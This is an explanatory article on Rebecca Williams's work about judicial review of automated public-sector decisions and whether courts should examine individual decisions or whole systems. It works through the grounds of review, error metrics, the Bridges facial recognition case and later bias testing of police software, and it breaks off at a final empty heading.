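# Rebecca Williams on reviewing algorithmic government decisions one by one or as systems

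## Rebecca Williams, judicial review and automated decisions

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make, or help make, decisions about people. Public bodies in the United Kingdom have used it in welfare, policing, immigration and education, and more will probably do so. Lord Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, cited a 2024 survey by the National Audit Office in which 70% of government bodies were piloting AI or planning to use it, although it was not yet widely used.

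Someone who thinks a public body has decided their case unlawfully can ask a court for judicial review. The court tests whether the body acted lawfully, and does not retake the decision on its merits. A typical claim concerns one decision about one person, and reaches the court after an official has made that decision. But a single software tool may produce thousands of decisions, and a fault in the tool can affect all of them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), warned that harms from AI "may happen at a huge scale and very quickly". Should the law then examine each decision, or the software? Individual review examines a single decision, usually after the event. System-level review examines the tool and its use across all the people it affects, including its data, its error rates and its designers' choices.

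Rebecca Williams, Professor of Public Law and Criminal Law at Oxford, has written on this problem since 2020. In her college profile, *Professor Rebecca Williams*, she describes co-running one of the country's first courses in law and computer science. Her main work on the subject is *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, which the Oxford Journal of Legal Studies published online in October 2021 and in print in 2022. It opens with the algorithm that generated A-level grades in 2020, during the pandemic. A pupil could have objected that her own grade was wrong, or that a method built on aggregate data was bound to misgrade pupils like her. The government eventually dropped the algorithm and used teachers' assessments instead.

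Williams's stated purpose is to work out how public law can get the benefits of ADM while avoiding its risks, and she is hopeful that it can. She does not present the contrast between individual and system-level review as her thesis. It is a way of ordering points she makes in several places.

One of those places is a 2021 briefing that the Legal Education Foundation, a charity, commissioned from Williams, the internet lawyer Lilian Edwards and the computer scientist Reuben Binns. According to the foundation's summary, *Legal and Regulatory Frameworks Governing the use of Automated Decision Making* (2021), they found that four bodies of law apply (data protection, equality, judicial review and contract) and judged the overall framework "complex, piecemeal and insufficient to secure transparency". They also found that existing law makes it harder to catch faults at the design stage, before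 anyone suffers harm.

The briefing contributed to a consultation by the Law Commission, which recommends law reform for England and Wales. According to the Commission's *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025), the consultation closed in July 2021. The Commission paused the programme in February 2023 and resumed work after the general election of July 2024. The ten projects it chose include one on automated decision-making in the public sector.

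Williams returned to the subject in the slides for a talk, *Accountable Algorithms and Criminal Justice* (2024). She also wrote a chapter with David Freeman Engstrom of Stanford, *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law*, which appeared in *The Oxford Handbook of Algorithmic Governance and the Law* in February 2026.

### Rules-based systems and machine learning

An algorithm need not involve a computer. Williams points out that a decision tree drawn by hand on paper is one, and that public authorities have used such tools for years, including a form for sorting prisoners into categories. A rules-based system is the computer version. Programmers write every step as an "if–then" rule, so even if the system is complicated, someone with access to the rules can follow how an input led to an output.

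In machine learning, developers give an algorithm a body of data, and the algorithm builds a mathematical model from it. In supervised learning the examples carry labels ("fraud", "not fraud"), while in unsupervised learning the algorithm looks for patterns without them. Deep learning, a type of machine learning, passes the data through an input layer, a series of hidden layers of connected nodes, and an output layer. Developers do not write the rule that links input to output, and it is hard to work out from the finished model.

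Williams thinks automation can give a court more to review. An official may apply a vague test by experience and never spell it out, whereas a programmer has to state the criteria, and even in supervised learning someone has to choose the labels. In her slides in the University of Oxford's *Developing Law and Regulation for Technology* (2021), she calls this a "greater surface area for admin law to bite". She expects judges to defer less to public bodies as a result, because choices that used to fall within an official's general discretion become explicit and open to challenge.

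### The grounds of judicial review

Statutes have so far been the main control on ADM, but they leave gaps. When Williams wrote, Article 22 of the UK's data protection regulation restricted decisions based solely on automated processing. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, explains that since 5 February 2026 a new Article 22C has required safeguards for significant decisions of this kind, including the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the outcome. Those safeguards don't apply where a human is meaningfully involved, even if the software heavily influenced the result, but judicial review is not limited in this way.

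Williams compares the reviewing court to a referee, who intervenes when a player breaks a rule, not when the result looks wrong. The rules come in five groups.

A public body must have jurisdiction, meaning the legal power to make the decision. Statutes often allow an authority to do Y if X has happened, and the authority must be right about X. In *South Yorkshire Transport* (1993), the House of Lords suggested that where X is a loose term, a court can set a reasonable range of meanings and let the authority choose within it. Williams asks how that approach would work if a machine-learning system determined whether X had happened. The court would need a standard for judging whether the system's answer was reasonable, and several are available.

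The procedure must also be fair. The decision-maker must hear from the right people, may have to give reasons, and must not be biased. In administrative law, "bias" traditionally means that the decision-maker has a stake in the outcome, as a judge does who owns shares in one of the parties, whereas in discussions of software it means errors or burdens that fall unevenly on different groups. Williams therefore thinks the traditional rule will be of little use against ADM. She puts more weight on cases in which courts have asked whether the authority chose a fair kind of process, and she expects claimants to use them to challenge the choice of one form of ADM over another.

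The third group concerns what goes into the decision. An authority must consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, though it normally decides how much weight to give each relevant factor. Machine learning is hard to reconcile with this rule because it relies on correlation. Williams draws her example from a marketing exercise that listed the brands most popular with each side in the 2016 Brexit referendum. Suppose, absurdly, that a public body were entitled to consider how someone had voted, and that buying HP Sauce predicted a Leave vote. Could its software take that purchase into account? A human official who did so would seem to be acting improperly, since we expect relevant factors to have some causal bearing on the matter. Yet the software might be right more often than the official. Williams leaves the question open and says that the law of relevance will have to become much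 more sophisticated to answer it.

Two related rules require an authority to exercise its own judgment. It may not delegate a power that Parliament gave it, although the courts allow considerable delegation to officials because government could not otherwise function. It also may not fetter its discretion, which means applying a policy or a tool's output so rigidly that nobody considers the individual case. English councils have used scoring systems to allocate disability support, and the courts upheld these systems largely because the score was only a starting point.

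The last grounds, reasonableness and proportionality, reach furthest into the substance of a decision. Proportionality asks whether a measure is suitable for its aim, whether it goes no further than necessary, and whether it strikes a fair balance between benefit and cost. Reasonableness is traditionally the looser test, but Williams notes cases in which judges struck down measures that could not rationally achieve their purpose or did more harm than good. She suggests using these cases to challenge feedback loops, in which a tool's prediction helps bring about the outcome it predicts. For example, if a tool predicts that an offender will reoffend, and a court therefore imposes prison instead of a community sentence, the prison term itself raises the chance of reoffending.

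For proportionality and reasonableness, Williams separates the decision to adopt a system from the output it later gives. Her treatment of fair procedure also covers the choice of system. This suggests she thinks the existing grounds can support review of both systems and individual decisions without new legislation. Much of this is a forecast, however. In AUSPUBLAW's *Combatting the Code book forum* (2025), the legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng credits Williams with showing how many grounds have potential in AI cases, but explains that a comparison limited to challenges actually brought in Britain, Australia and the United States ended up focusing on rationality.

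### Guidance before the event

Lawyers use *ex ante* for what happens before a system or decision takes effect and *ex post* for what happens after. Borrowing the phrase "judge over your shoulder", Williams says that judicial review aims to provide "positive ex ante guidance, as well as challenging conclusions ex post", although it looks like a purely *ex post* remedy. Other authorities can learn from a judgment against one of them what to put right before they buy or switch on something similar. She adds that government benefits in practice, because lawful decisions increase public trust and people cooperate more readily with bodies they trust.

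For this to work, judges have to be specific. Williams thinks it would have been unhelpful if the Court of Appeal in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), a challenge to police use of facial recognition, had said only that the force had not done enough. Being specific requires judges to examine technical evidence, which they have traditionally preferred to avoid in these cases.

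The guidance also depends on a case reaching judgment. Williams records that campaigners threatened or began legal action over both the A-level algorithm and a Home Office tool for streaming visa applications, but no court heard either case because the authorities abandoned the systems first. That gave the claimants what they wanted but left other public bodies without a ruling to learn from. Even where rulings exist, they can be hard to follow. Williams observes that even on a matter as familiar as cost, the courts have sometimes let authorities take it into account and sometimes not, for reasons that are not obvious.

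Official opinion is divided on how well judicial review can deal with automated decisions. The Law Commission's 2025 programme, quoted in SCL's *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform*, calls it "not well-suited to scrutinising decisions made using ADM" (automated decision-making), because public law developed to hold human officials to account. In a speech that August, Sales (2025) expected judicial review to fill gaps between regulatory regimes and potentially to supply "a form of ex ante guidance". Williams is closer to Sales, but her optimism is conditional. She wrote in 2021 that administrative law can do useful work if it becomes "more nuanced and advanced", which implies that it was not yet nuanced or advanced enough.

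### Suns and lightning bolts

Much of the knowledge the law would need concerns measurement. Williams explains this with an imaginary system trained to pick out pictures of suns and reject pictures of lightning bolts. Given 14 suns and 9 bolts, 23 pictures in all, it finds 4 of the suns and correctly rejects 6 of the bolts. It misses the other 10 suns and wrongly marks 3 bolts as suns.

| | Really a sun | Really a bolt | Total |
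|---|---|---|---|
| **Marked as a sun** | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| **Rejected** | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| **Total** | 14 | 9 | 23 |

Each metric, or measure of performance, is a fraction from this table. Two of them are calculated within a single column, which groups shapes by what they really were. *Sensitivity* is the share of real suns that the system found, 4/14 or about 29%. *Specificity* is the share of real bolts that it rejected, 6/9 or about 67%.

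Two more measures start from the system's answer and use the figures in a single row. *Precision* is the share of shapes marked as suns that really were suns, 4/7 or about 57%. *Negative predictive value* is the share of rejected shapes that really were bolts, 6/16 or 37.5%. *Accuracy* is the share of all shapes that the system classified correctly, (4 + 6)/23 or about 43%.

The same system, on the same day, scores anywhere from 29% to 67%, depending on the measure. Williams says the choice of measure depends on which mistakes matter most, so accuracy isn't always the best one, even though it covers every case. If the suns were cancers, the 10 missed ones would probably be far worse than the 3 false alarms, and sensitivity would be more useful to a hospital than accuracy.

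Sensitivity alone is not an adequate measure either. As Williams remarked in 2024, a perfectly sensitive system "would just pick up everyone". A program that called every shape a sun would find all 14 suns, for a sensitivity of 100%, but would reject none of the bolts. It would also be right about 14 of the 23 shapes, an accuracy of 61%, which is higher than the original system's.

Accuracy and precision also depend on the mix of cases. If the same 14 suns were mixed with 986 bolts, a program that rejected everything would be 98.6% accurate without finding a single sun. The original system, with its sensitivity and specificity unchanged, would wrongly mark about 329 bolts as suns alongside its 4 correct finds, and its precision would drop from 57% to roughly 1%. A supplier's figure from one setting may therefore be a poor guide to performance in another, which matters when an authority is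 searching a large population for a few people.

None of these fractions can be calculated from a single decision. Someone the system wrongly flagged may be able to prove that they are a false positive. To find out whether such errors are common, a court would need the results for everyone else the system flagged. To calculate the system's sensitivity, it would also need to know which of the people the system did not flag should have been flagged.

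## What review of a single decision can and cannot reveal

In several parts of her article, Williams gives reasons why looking at a single decision is not enough. She doesn't present them as one argument, but together they form one with five steps.

### Bias across many cases

A single case rarely reveals bias, or what Williams calls "uneven accuracy across subgroups", because detecting it requires comparing groups. Suppose software wrongly flags 2% of men's benefit claims as suspicious and 6% of women's. A wrongly flagged woman has the same complaint as a wrongly flagged man, and only the error rates across many cases reveal the difference. Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, adds that bias in an opaque system may be very hard to detect until there are enough decisions to form a pattern.

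Rules-based software is a partial exception because, unlike most machine learning, it applies rules that people can read. If a programmer has typed in the wrong pension age, one case may be enough to expose the mistake, and anyone who reads the rule can see who else it will affect.

Williams also expects machine-learning systems to be biased because of how developers make them. Officials are supposed to judge objectively, and their prejudices interfere by accident, but developers train a system to reproduce patterns in existing data, including any inequality left by earlier decisions. She claims we can be more certain that software will be biased than that officials will, though she does not conclude that software must be more biased. In her view, we can also measure the bias in software and how well attempts to remove it work, while we know much less about either with officials. She argues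 that because we can measure bias in software, we have a stronger duty to do so.

Mistakes are hard to measure in some settings. If officials refuse someone a visa, nobody finds out whether that person would have overstayed. In her 2024 slides, Williams accepts that some predictions have no "ground truth", meaning no fact to check them against. An authority can still compare refusal rates between groups, but it can't easily tell which refusals were mistakes.

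### Does a machine wrong more people?

Software can repeat one flaw across a whole caseload. Citing the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, Williams writes that a flawed system may operate on a much greater scale than any individual official. She adds that even if its error rate is lower, it will affect more people because it will make many more decisions.

But a system usually replaces many officials. In an invented caseload of 100,000 claims, officials who decide 10% wrongly would wrong 10,000 people, while a machine that decides 5% wrongly would wrong 5,000. The machine makes far more mistakes than any single official did, but it harms half as many people as the officials did between them. To harm more people than they did, it would have to decide more than 200,000 claims. That could happen, since automation makes checking cheap and an authority that used to check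 a sample might start checking everyone, but expanding the checks would be a further choice by the authority.

The part of the scale argument that still holds is about who suffers the errors. Suppose 10,000 of the claimants have irregular earnings, officials err equally often with everyone, and the machine errs only with those 10,000.

| | Claimants | Wrongly decided by officials | Wrongly decided by the machine |
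|---|---|---|---|
| **Irregular earnings** | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 5,000 (50%) |
| **Everyone else** | 90,000 | 9,000 (10%) | 0 |
| **Total** | 100,000 | 10,000 (10%) | 5,000 (5%) |

The overall error rate has halved, but for people with irregular earnings it has risen fivefold. They also have less chance of a better result next time, because the software will normally give the same answer to the same facts, whereas a second official might get right a claim that the first misjudged.

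People can cause shared errors too, as when a department issues bad guidance to all its staff. A shared flaw is also easier to repair than thousands of unrelated mistakes, once someone has found it. But nobody could detect this one from the headline accuracy of 95%, or from any one of the 5,000 files. Williams says that if a system makes fewer but more significant errors, the onus to find and correct them is greater. The invented figures support that point, but not her claim that more people will necessarily suffer.

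Scale also makes a remedy harder to design. Sales points out that by the time a court finds one automated decision unlawful, the authority may have made many similar ones over a long period. He suggests that judges may need to devise orders that give the authority time to put things right without scrapping an expensive and generally effective system.

### Upstream choices and correlations

Many of the choices that affect a claimant come long before she makes her claim. People select the training data, label them and decide how to measure success. Williams notes that these people will probably work for private companies and may regard the choices as technical. She thinks some are policy choices, which the public authority has to make and answer for. The authority may therefore need to investigate a system, or even help design it, before buying it.

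An individual can raise some upstream issues. One is whether an authority may lawfully use ADM to carry out a particular statutory function, which the Law Commission says is not yet settled in law. Sales thinks an official should ask this first. Any affected person could raise the question, and the answer would not depend on error rates.

Correlation is harder to challenge from one case. In Williams's HP Sauce example, software treats buying the sauce as a sign that someone voted for Brexit. Suppose that 70% of buyers did. A buyer who voted Remain could prove that the software was wrong about her, but she could not prove from her case alone that the sauce was a bad clue, because the 70% is a fact about buyers in general.

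Lawyers expect a reason for a decision to be more than a good predictor. Sales says courts should check that the official considered, among other things, whether each input has an "explainable and ultimately justifiable link" to the purpose of the decision. Buying sauce would probably fail that test, however well it predicted votes. A court could apply the test in a single case, provided the claimant could find out that buying sauce had affected the decision.

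### What one claimant can achieve

Williams's own article contains much of the case for individual review, starting with the courts' willingness to review an authority's choice of procedure. In *The Lord Chancellor v Detention Action* (2015), which concerned tight time limits in immigration appeals, the Court of Appeal held that the courts ultimately decide whether a system respects "the irreducible minimum of fairness".

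Sales is wary of building on that case. He explains that in *R (A)* (2021) the Supreme Court narrowed the grounds for challenging a policy as a whole. A court must ask whether officials can operate the policy lawfully, or whether it is clear from the outset that they will deal with a material and identifiable number of cases unlawfully. The judges rejected a broader test of inherent unfairness, partly because it might draw courts into statistical exercises they are not well equipped to carry out. This is a serious obstacle to system-level review under the common law, since uneven error is a statistical matter.

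Protections designed for individuals, such as the right to know the "gist", or substance, of the case against you, can sometimes help reveal the basis for a decision. The judgment in *Bourgass*, published by the National Archives, describes a prisoner held in segregation for alleged "involvement in the planning of an assault". His solicitor repeatedly asked for an outline of the evidence. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2015) reports that the Supreme Court held his segregation beyond 72 hours unlawful because a senior prison officer, not the Secretary of State, had made the decision. Lord Reed also said that letting a prisoner put his side is "largely valueless" if nobody has told him the gist of the allegations.

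Williams infers that where the law requires a gist, as it usually does when someone's liberty is at stake, an authority probably cannot lawfully use a system too opaque to provide one. If she is right, a single prisoner's claim could rule out a whole class of software for that purpose.

A similar case arose in Houston, Texas, where the school district scored its teachers with a privately developed algorithm and could end their contracts over poor scores. The teachers argued that they had no meaningful way to check the calculations. In 2017 a federal court refused the district's request to decide the claim in its favour without a trial. The teachers did not have to prove that the algorithm was inaccurate or biased to defeat that request. The parties then settled, and the district stopped using the scores.

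*Loomis* (2016) shows a weaker form of protection. A Wisconsin court had sentenced the defendant partly on a score from COMPAS, a private company's tool for predicting reoffending. He lost his appeal, but the state's Supreme Court ruled that judges may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. These limits may help a later defendant whose judge would otherwise have relied on the score, but the ruling does not establish whether the scores are wrong more often for some groups than for others.

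### The human check

Restrictions like those in *Loomis* are needed because people trust software too readily. They tend to believe information from a computer even when other sources contradict it (automation bias), and to watch a computer less carefully because they expect few errors (automation complacency). Fraser and Stardust (2025) interviewed 20 Australian litigators, campaigners and scholars for *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*. One interviewee recalled staff telling people on the phone that they had to trust the answer because it came from the system.

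Williams sees the rules against fettering and delegation as useful here. Sales would want an official to show that she had the authority and competence to change the decision and had considered all the relevant data. *Humans in the lead* (2026), by the London public-sector technology body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, similarly calls for review that is "more than a token gesture".

A reviewer may notice that a claimant's circumstances are unusual, but even a conscientious reviewer sees one file at a time and is unlikely to notice that the software is wrong about half of similar claimants. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal did not accept a human check as a substitute for investigating bias.

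The courts also apply the rule against fettering with varying strictness. Williams places *EK (Ivory Coast) v The Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2014) near the lenient end, where they let officials apply a policy fairly automatically. It concerned a student who had applied to stay in the UK under a points-based system. An immigration tribunal had held in another case that fairness required officials to let an applicant answer objections he could not have known about. In *EK*, the Court of Appeal found that the Home Secretary had no obligation to give notice, according to *Sukhjeet Kaur v The Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2015), a case note from the barristers' chambers 1MCB.

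Williams fears that ADM will pull officials towards that end of the range, where speed and efficiency come first even if some individuals suffer injustice. She expects the injustice to fall disproportionately on people who are already disadvantaged, because their disadvantage is in the training data. Sales, who sat in *EK*, gives more weight to the benefits of consistency, though he too suggests that where the law gives officials a discretion, the rule against fettering may limit AI to helping them.

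### Testing the patient

Williams uses a comparison to precision medicine to question the idea that software could treat people more individually than any policy because it can take account of so many details about each of them. The cancer drug vemurafenib works only for patients whose cancer has the genetic mutation V600E BRAF. Researchers established this by studying groups, but doctors still test each patient for the mutation before offering the drug.

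Targeted advertising has no such second step, and neither do many predictions about people in public administration. Once the system predicts that someone belongs in a category, the authority acts on the prediction and may have no way to test whether it is true. A patient can also choose to take a toxic drug for a small chance of a large benefit, but someone subject to an official decision usually has no such choice. Williams concludes that an automated system may treat people less individually than an official who follows a general rule but can depart from it.

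By 2024 Williams was proposing a legal duty for authorities to check predictions against the facts where they can. Courts could also use the "necessity" part of proportionality to ask whether the authority had to act before the facts were known. Her example comes from research by Rodolfa and colleagues, in which a system flags people for help from social services, but the help starts only if they do end up back in court.

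That safeguard comes too late if the aim is to prevent the event. It's also unavailable where there is no fact to check. Error rates across the group may then be the best guide to how far to trust the prediction, and measuring them requires reviewing the system.

### Cases that end without a ruling

Litigation can change a system without producing any case law, as the challenges to the A-level algorithm and the visa-streaming tool showed. The government withdrew both tools, which benefited everyone affected, including people who had never complained. But no judge had decided what the authorities should have tested before using them.

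Maxwell and Tomlinson, writing while the visa challenge was still under way, said that campaigners found out about such tools mainly through freedom of information requests and anecdotes. This method was slow and piecemeal, and might uncover a problem only after the system had affected thousands of people. Maxwell and Tomlinson added that secrecy can also prevent courts from clarifying the law.

Fraser and Stardust conclude from their interviews that Australian law has similar limits and deals far better with concrete harm to individuals than with collective harm, such as discrimination built into an algorithm. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses told them that litigation is a poor way to fix systemic error "because you can always settle", and that settling will usually suit the claimant. Terry Carney, a long-serving tribunal member, described a more cynical practice, in which a powerful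 defendant settles cases one by one to hide a systemic problem and avoid a judgment.

Carney thought this had helped to delay effective litigation over Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare. Tribunal decisions, an ombudsman's report and a Senate committee's report all failed to stop the scheme, but a class action succeeded. The government agreed to repay more than A$751 million and withdraw over A$1 billion in debt notices. This too was a settlement and set no binding precedent.

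Individual claimants also carry a heavy burden on behalf of everyone else, because they face stress and publicity and may have to pay the other side's costs if they lose. These findings are the views of people the researchers recruited through their own networks and recommendations, and Australia has no federal bill of rights, so the findings can't be applied directly to Britain.

But some of the same obstacles exist in England. Sales notes that the Administrative Court, which hears judicial review claims, has no formal process for examining claims involving the same algorithm together. Claimants must also start promptly, and within three months, unless the court extends the deadline. That leaves very little time to gather evidence about an opaque system. Some claimants may not know that software was involved. Public Law Project's *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector AI* (2024)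 recommends that authorities tell people when software was involved in a decision, at the time they communicate it.

Sales suggests that courts could use pilot cases or group litigation, and be more willing to extend the time limit. Where there are signs of a systemic problem, he would also require the authority to explain how its system works and what results it produces in other cases, because the authority holds that information. A single claim could then lead the court to examine the whole system, but the claimant would first need some evidence that the problem went beyond her own case.

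## The Bridges case: the equality duty and testing for bias

In *Bridges*, one man's claim did lead judges to examine a whole system. They relied on the public sector equality duty (PSED) in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010. Whenever a public authority exercises its functions, it must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity, and foster good relations between people who share a protected characteristic and people who don't. Protected characteristics include race, sex, age, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, and pregnancy and maternity.

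The duty grew out of the public inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager. The inquiry reported in 1999 and found institutional racism. Until then, an authority was liable only if someone could show it had acted unlawfully. In 2000, Parliament required authorities to look for problems in their own practices, at first only in relation to race. As the Court of Appeal explained in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), an authority must think about whether a policy that looks neutral might burden some groups more than others.

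An authority must do this before it adopts a policy and keep doing it afterwards, because the duty is continuing. The duty is also non-delegable, so the authority can't leave it to a supplier. If the authority lacks the information it needs, it must take reasonable steps to get it, though the law does not demand the impossible. The duty concerns process, not outcome, so an authority that has thought rigorously about equality may decide for itself how much weight to give it.

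### Edward Bridges and AFR Locate

South Wales Police began using a live facial recognition system called AFR Locate in May 2017. Cameras on a van or a pole film people as they pass. The software measures each face, turns the measurements into numbers, and compares them with the faces on a watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and a score above a threshold set by the police triggers an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more of the people the police want but also flags more innocent people. After an alert, an officer compares the two images and may send colleagues to speak to the person. The system immediately deletes the facial data of everyone who doesn't trigger an alert.

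By April 2019 the force had used AFR Locate about 50 times, with watchlists of 400 to 800 people. It may have scanned around 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018.

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who lives in Cardiff, said the cameras had filmed him twice, in a shopping street in December 2017 and outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist and no officer stopped him, so he had no mistaken decision to complain about. With support from the campaign group Liberty, he challenged both deployments and the force's continuing use of the system.

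The Divisional Court, part of the High Court, dismissed his claim in September 2019. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on three of five grounds. One ground was privacy. The police may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law", and the judges found that too much was left to individual officers because there was no clear guidance on who could be on a watchlist or where officers could use the cameras. Another ground was the force's data protection assessment, which was deficient because it rested on the assumption that the system did not infringe the right to privacy.

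Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges weighed the potentially large benefits of the system against its effect on him, which they thought minor, and held that the number of other people affected did not give it more weight. They therefore assessed proportionality by the effect on one person, and compared groups only under the equality duty.

### What the police figures left out

As the judges recorded in *R (Bridges)*, Bridges complained that the force had never properly considered the risk that facial recognition would misidentify women and people from ethnic minorities more often. He relied on scientific evidence that this can happen, but did not allege that AFR Locate itself discriminated. The Divisional Court called part of his case "mere speculation", because nobody had given it a reason to think this particular software was biased. The Court of Appeal said this put "the cart before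 the horse", because the equality duty is meant to stop an authority from overlooking information it ought to have.

The force relied on a police constable, Dominic Edgell, who had reviewed about a year of deployments.

| | Alerts | True | False | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Men** | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| **Women** | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |
| **Total** | 290 | 82 | 208 | 72% |

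Edgell also looked at ethnicity. He classed people as "white north European" in 98% of the true alerts and 98.5% of the false ones. He concluded that he had seen no bias by sex or ethnicity.

The figures for men and women differ, but the gap doesn't prove bias. If fewer wanted women than wanted men walked past the cameras, a smaller share of the alerts for women would be true, even if the software misidentified both sexes equally often. Edgell's explanation was that many of the false alerts for women matched two people with very generic faces, whom the supplier would call "lambs".

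The ethnicity figures don't rule out bias either, though they look reassuring. Suppose 90,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B pass a camera.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **People who passed** | 90,000 | 1,000 |
| **False alerts** | 90 | 3 |
| **Share of all false alerts** | 97% | 3% |
| **False alerts per 1,000 people** | 1 | 3 |

Almost all the false alerts concern group A, yet an innocent member of group B is three times as likely to trigger one. Edgell knew each group's share of the false alerts, but to calculate the rates he also needed to know how many people from each group had passed without triggering an alert, and the system had deleted their data. He also had too few alerts to learn much about minorities. His percentages imply that only about five of the 290 concerned anyone he did not class as white north European.

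The judges accepted that the force could not recover this information, because the deletion was a privacy safeguard. But they said the software might still have an inbuilt bias "which needs to be tested". Testers can check for this bias without the deleted information by running the software on faces whose sex and ethnicity they already know.

### The experts and the supplier

Bridges's expert, Anil Jain, a professor of computer science at Michigan State University, explained that facial recognition software learns from training images, and that if these include too few people from one group, the software may more often wrongly flag members of that group or fail to recognise them. The force did not appear to know which images the developers had used, so Jain thought it would struggle to confirm whether the software was biased.

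Paul Roberts, who worked for the supplier, a subsidiary of NEC, replied that the precise make-up of the training data was commercially sensitive, but said it included roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. Jain answered that this was not enough to rule out bias, though without the data he couldn't say the software was biased either.

The judges declined to choose between the two men. They cared that the force had never tried to find out, "either directly or by way of independent verification", whether the software had an unacceptable bias. The supplier's wish for confidentiality might be understandable, but it did not release the force from its own duty. The judges also noted that the supplier had given its assurances in response to the lawsuit, not because the force had asked for them in order to comply with the PSED.

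The Divisional Court had been impressed that nobody would intervene until at least two people, including a police officer, had decided to act on a match. The Court of Appeal gave three reasons why this human check did not discharge the PSED. The duty concerns the process an authority follows, not whether it reaches the right result in a particular case. People also make mistakes, especially in identifying strangers, which is why judges warn juries about identification evidence. And the force could not learn from checking matches whether its software was biased, which was Bridges's complaint.

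The force also argued that it was still running a trial. The judges replied that the duty applies equally to trials, and that a trial, if anything, makes gathering information more important. They concluded that the force had not done all it reasonably could. According to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020), there was no clear evidence that AFR Locate was biased, and the force did not seek to appeal.

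### Williams's reading and the limits of the duty

Williams observes that the court said it was not its role to judge between the experts, but "went on to do something very similar". The judges did have to work through technical evidence to see why Edgell's percentages missed the point, and they accepted Jain's evidence that such software can be biased. But they did not have to decide whether NEC's training data was balanced, because even if Roberts was right about it, the force had not checked.

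Williams may also read the judgment as stricter than it is. She attributes to the court the view that, as a minimum, someone must know the mix of sexes and races in the training data, but that statement comes from the judges' summary of Jain's evidence. The judges themselves concluded that the force had to take reasonable steps to satisfy itself about bias, which seems to leave room for tests that measure errors directly, without access to the training data. If so, a supplier's secrecy is less of an obstacle than Williams feared when she proposed a "kitemark", a certificate from a body that had examined the data in confidence.

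*Bridges* is good evidence that an individual claim can produce a ruling on a system. The claimant didn't have to show that the software had made a mistake about him, or even that it was biased. But the ruling came more than three years after the force first used the software in public. The only remedy was a declaration, a formal statement that the force had acted unlawfully, and both sides agreed that this was enough.

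The case also "only deals with one set of tests", as Williams puts it. The PSED required the force to investigate whether errors fell unevenly by race or sex. It did not settle whether the police should use a system whose alerts were wrong 72% of the time, or how many wanted people the system could acceptably miss. The duty also does not cover every group. The benefit claimants with irregular earnings in the earlier invented example, about whom the software made far more mistakes, share no protected characteristic. The PSED would help them only if, for example, a disproportionate number were women or disabled. Williams suggests that the common law might fill this gap by requiring authorities to consider serious effects on other groups, with less freedom than usual to decide how much weight to give those effects.

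Even for protected groups, the public sector equality duty does not guarantee equal treatment. An authority could find a disparity, consider it rigorously and keep using the system without breaching the duty. A claimant would then need another ground, such as the Equality Act's separate prohibitions on discrimination.

### Later tests of police software

The Court of Appeal hoped that every force planning to use facial recognition would want to check for bias. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested NEC's software in 2023 for South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police. With the match threshold at 0.6, it found about one false match for every 6,000 faces against a watchlist of 10,000 people, and one for every 60,000 against a watchlist of 1,000. A senior Metropolitan Police official later told the High Court that the NPL had found no statistically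 significant differences by sex or race.

A test of a different system, retrospective facial recognition, produced a more worrying result. Police use this system to compare a picture from, say, a security camera with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they run around 25,000 of these searches a month, using an algorithm from the company Cognitec. The Home Office commissioned the test in winter 2023, although the police had been searching the database this way since 2013 and had upgraded the tool in 2021. The NPL's report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), is dated October 2025, and the Home Office published its summary that December.

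If the right person was in the database, the algorithm found them in over 99% of searches. That figure doesn't measure false positives, which Quinn, in *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, puts at 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. The rate for black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people. According to a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database, these rates came from a test at a "lower setting", and black women had a particularly high number of false positives. The Home Office said that at the setting police used, the algorithm was more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances", so the published rates may overstate the disparity in everyday searches.

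These two tests support the Court of Appeal's approach. British police were using both algorithms and people were checking the matches from each, but only testing showed which one had a problem. Knowing about bias does not always lead an authority to act on it, however. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the bias had been known for over a year, and that forces had successfully argued against a measure to reduce it because the measure produced fewer potential suspects. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had not been told. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

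The Home Office responded by buying a new algorithm, which it said the police could use without significant differences between groups. It also emphasised that a trained user and an investigating officer must look at every potential match, and asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces were using the tool.

The inspectors' findings, published in November 2026, give reason to doubt that human checks are enough. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises coverage in the Guardian, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was a lead, not evidence. Some made too few further enquiries before acting, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the results. Users also uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors said the algorithm was still more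 likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

### Thompson and Carlo

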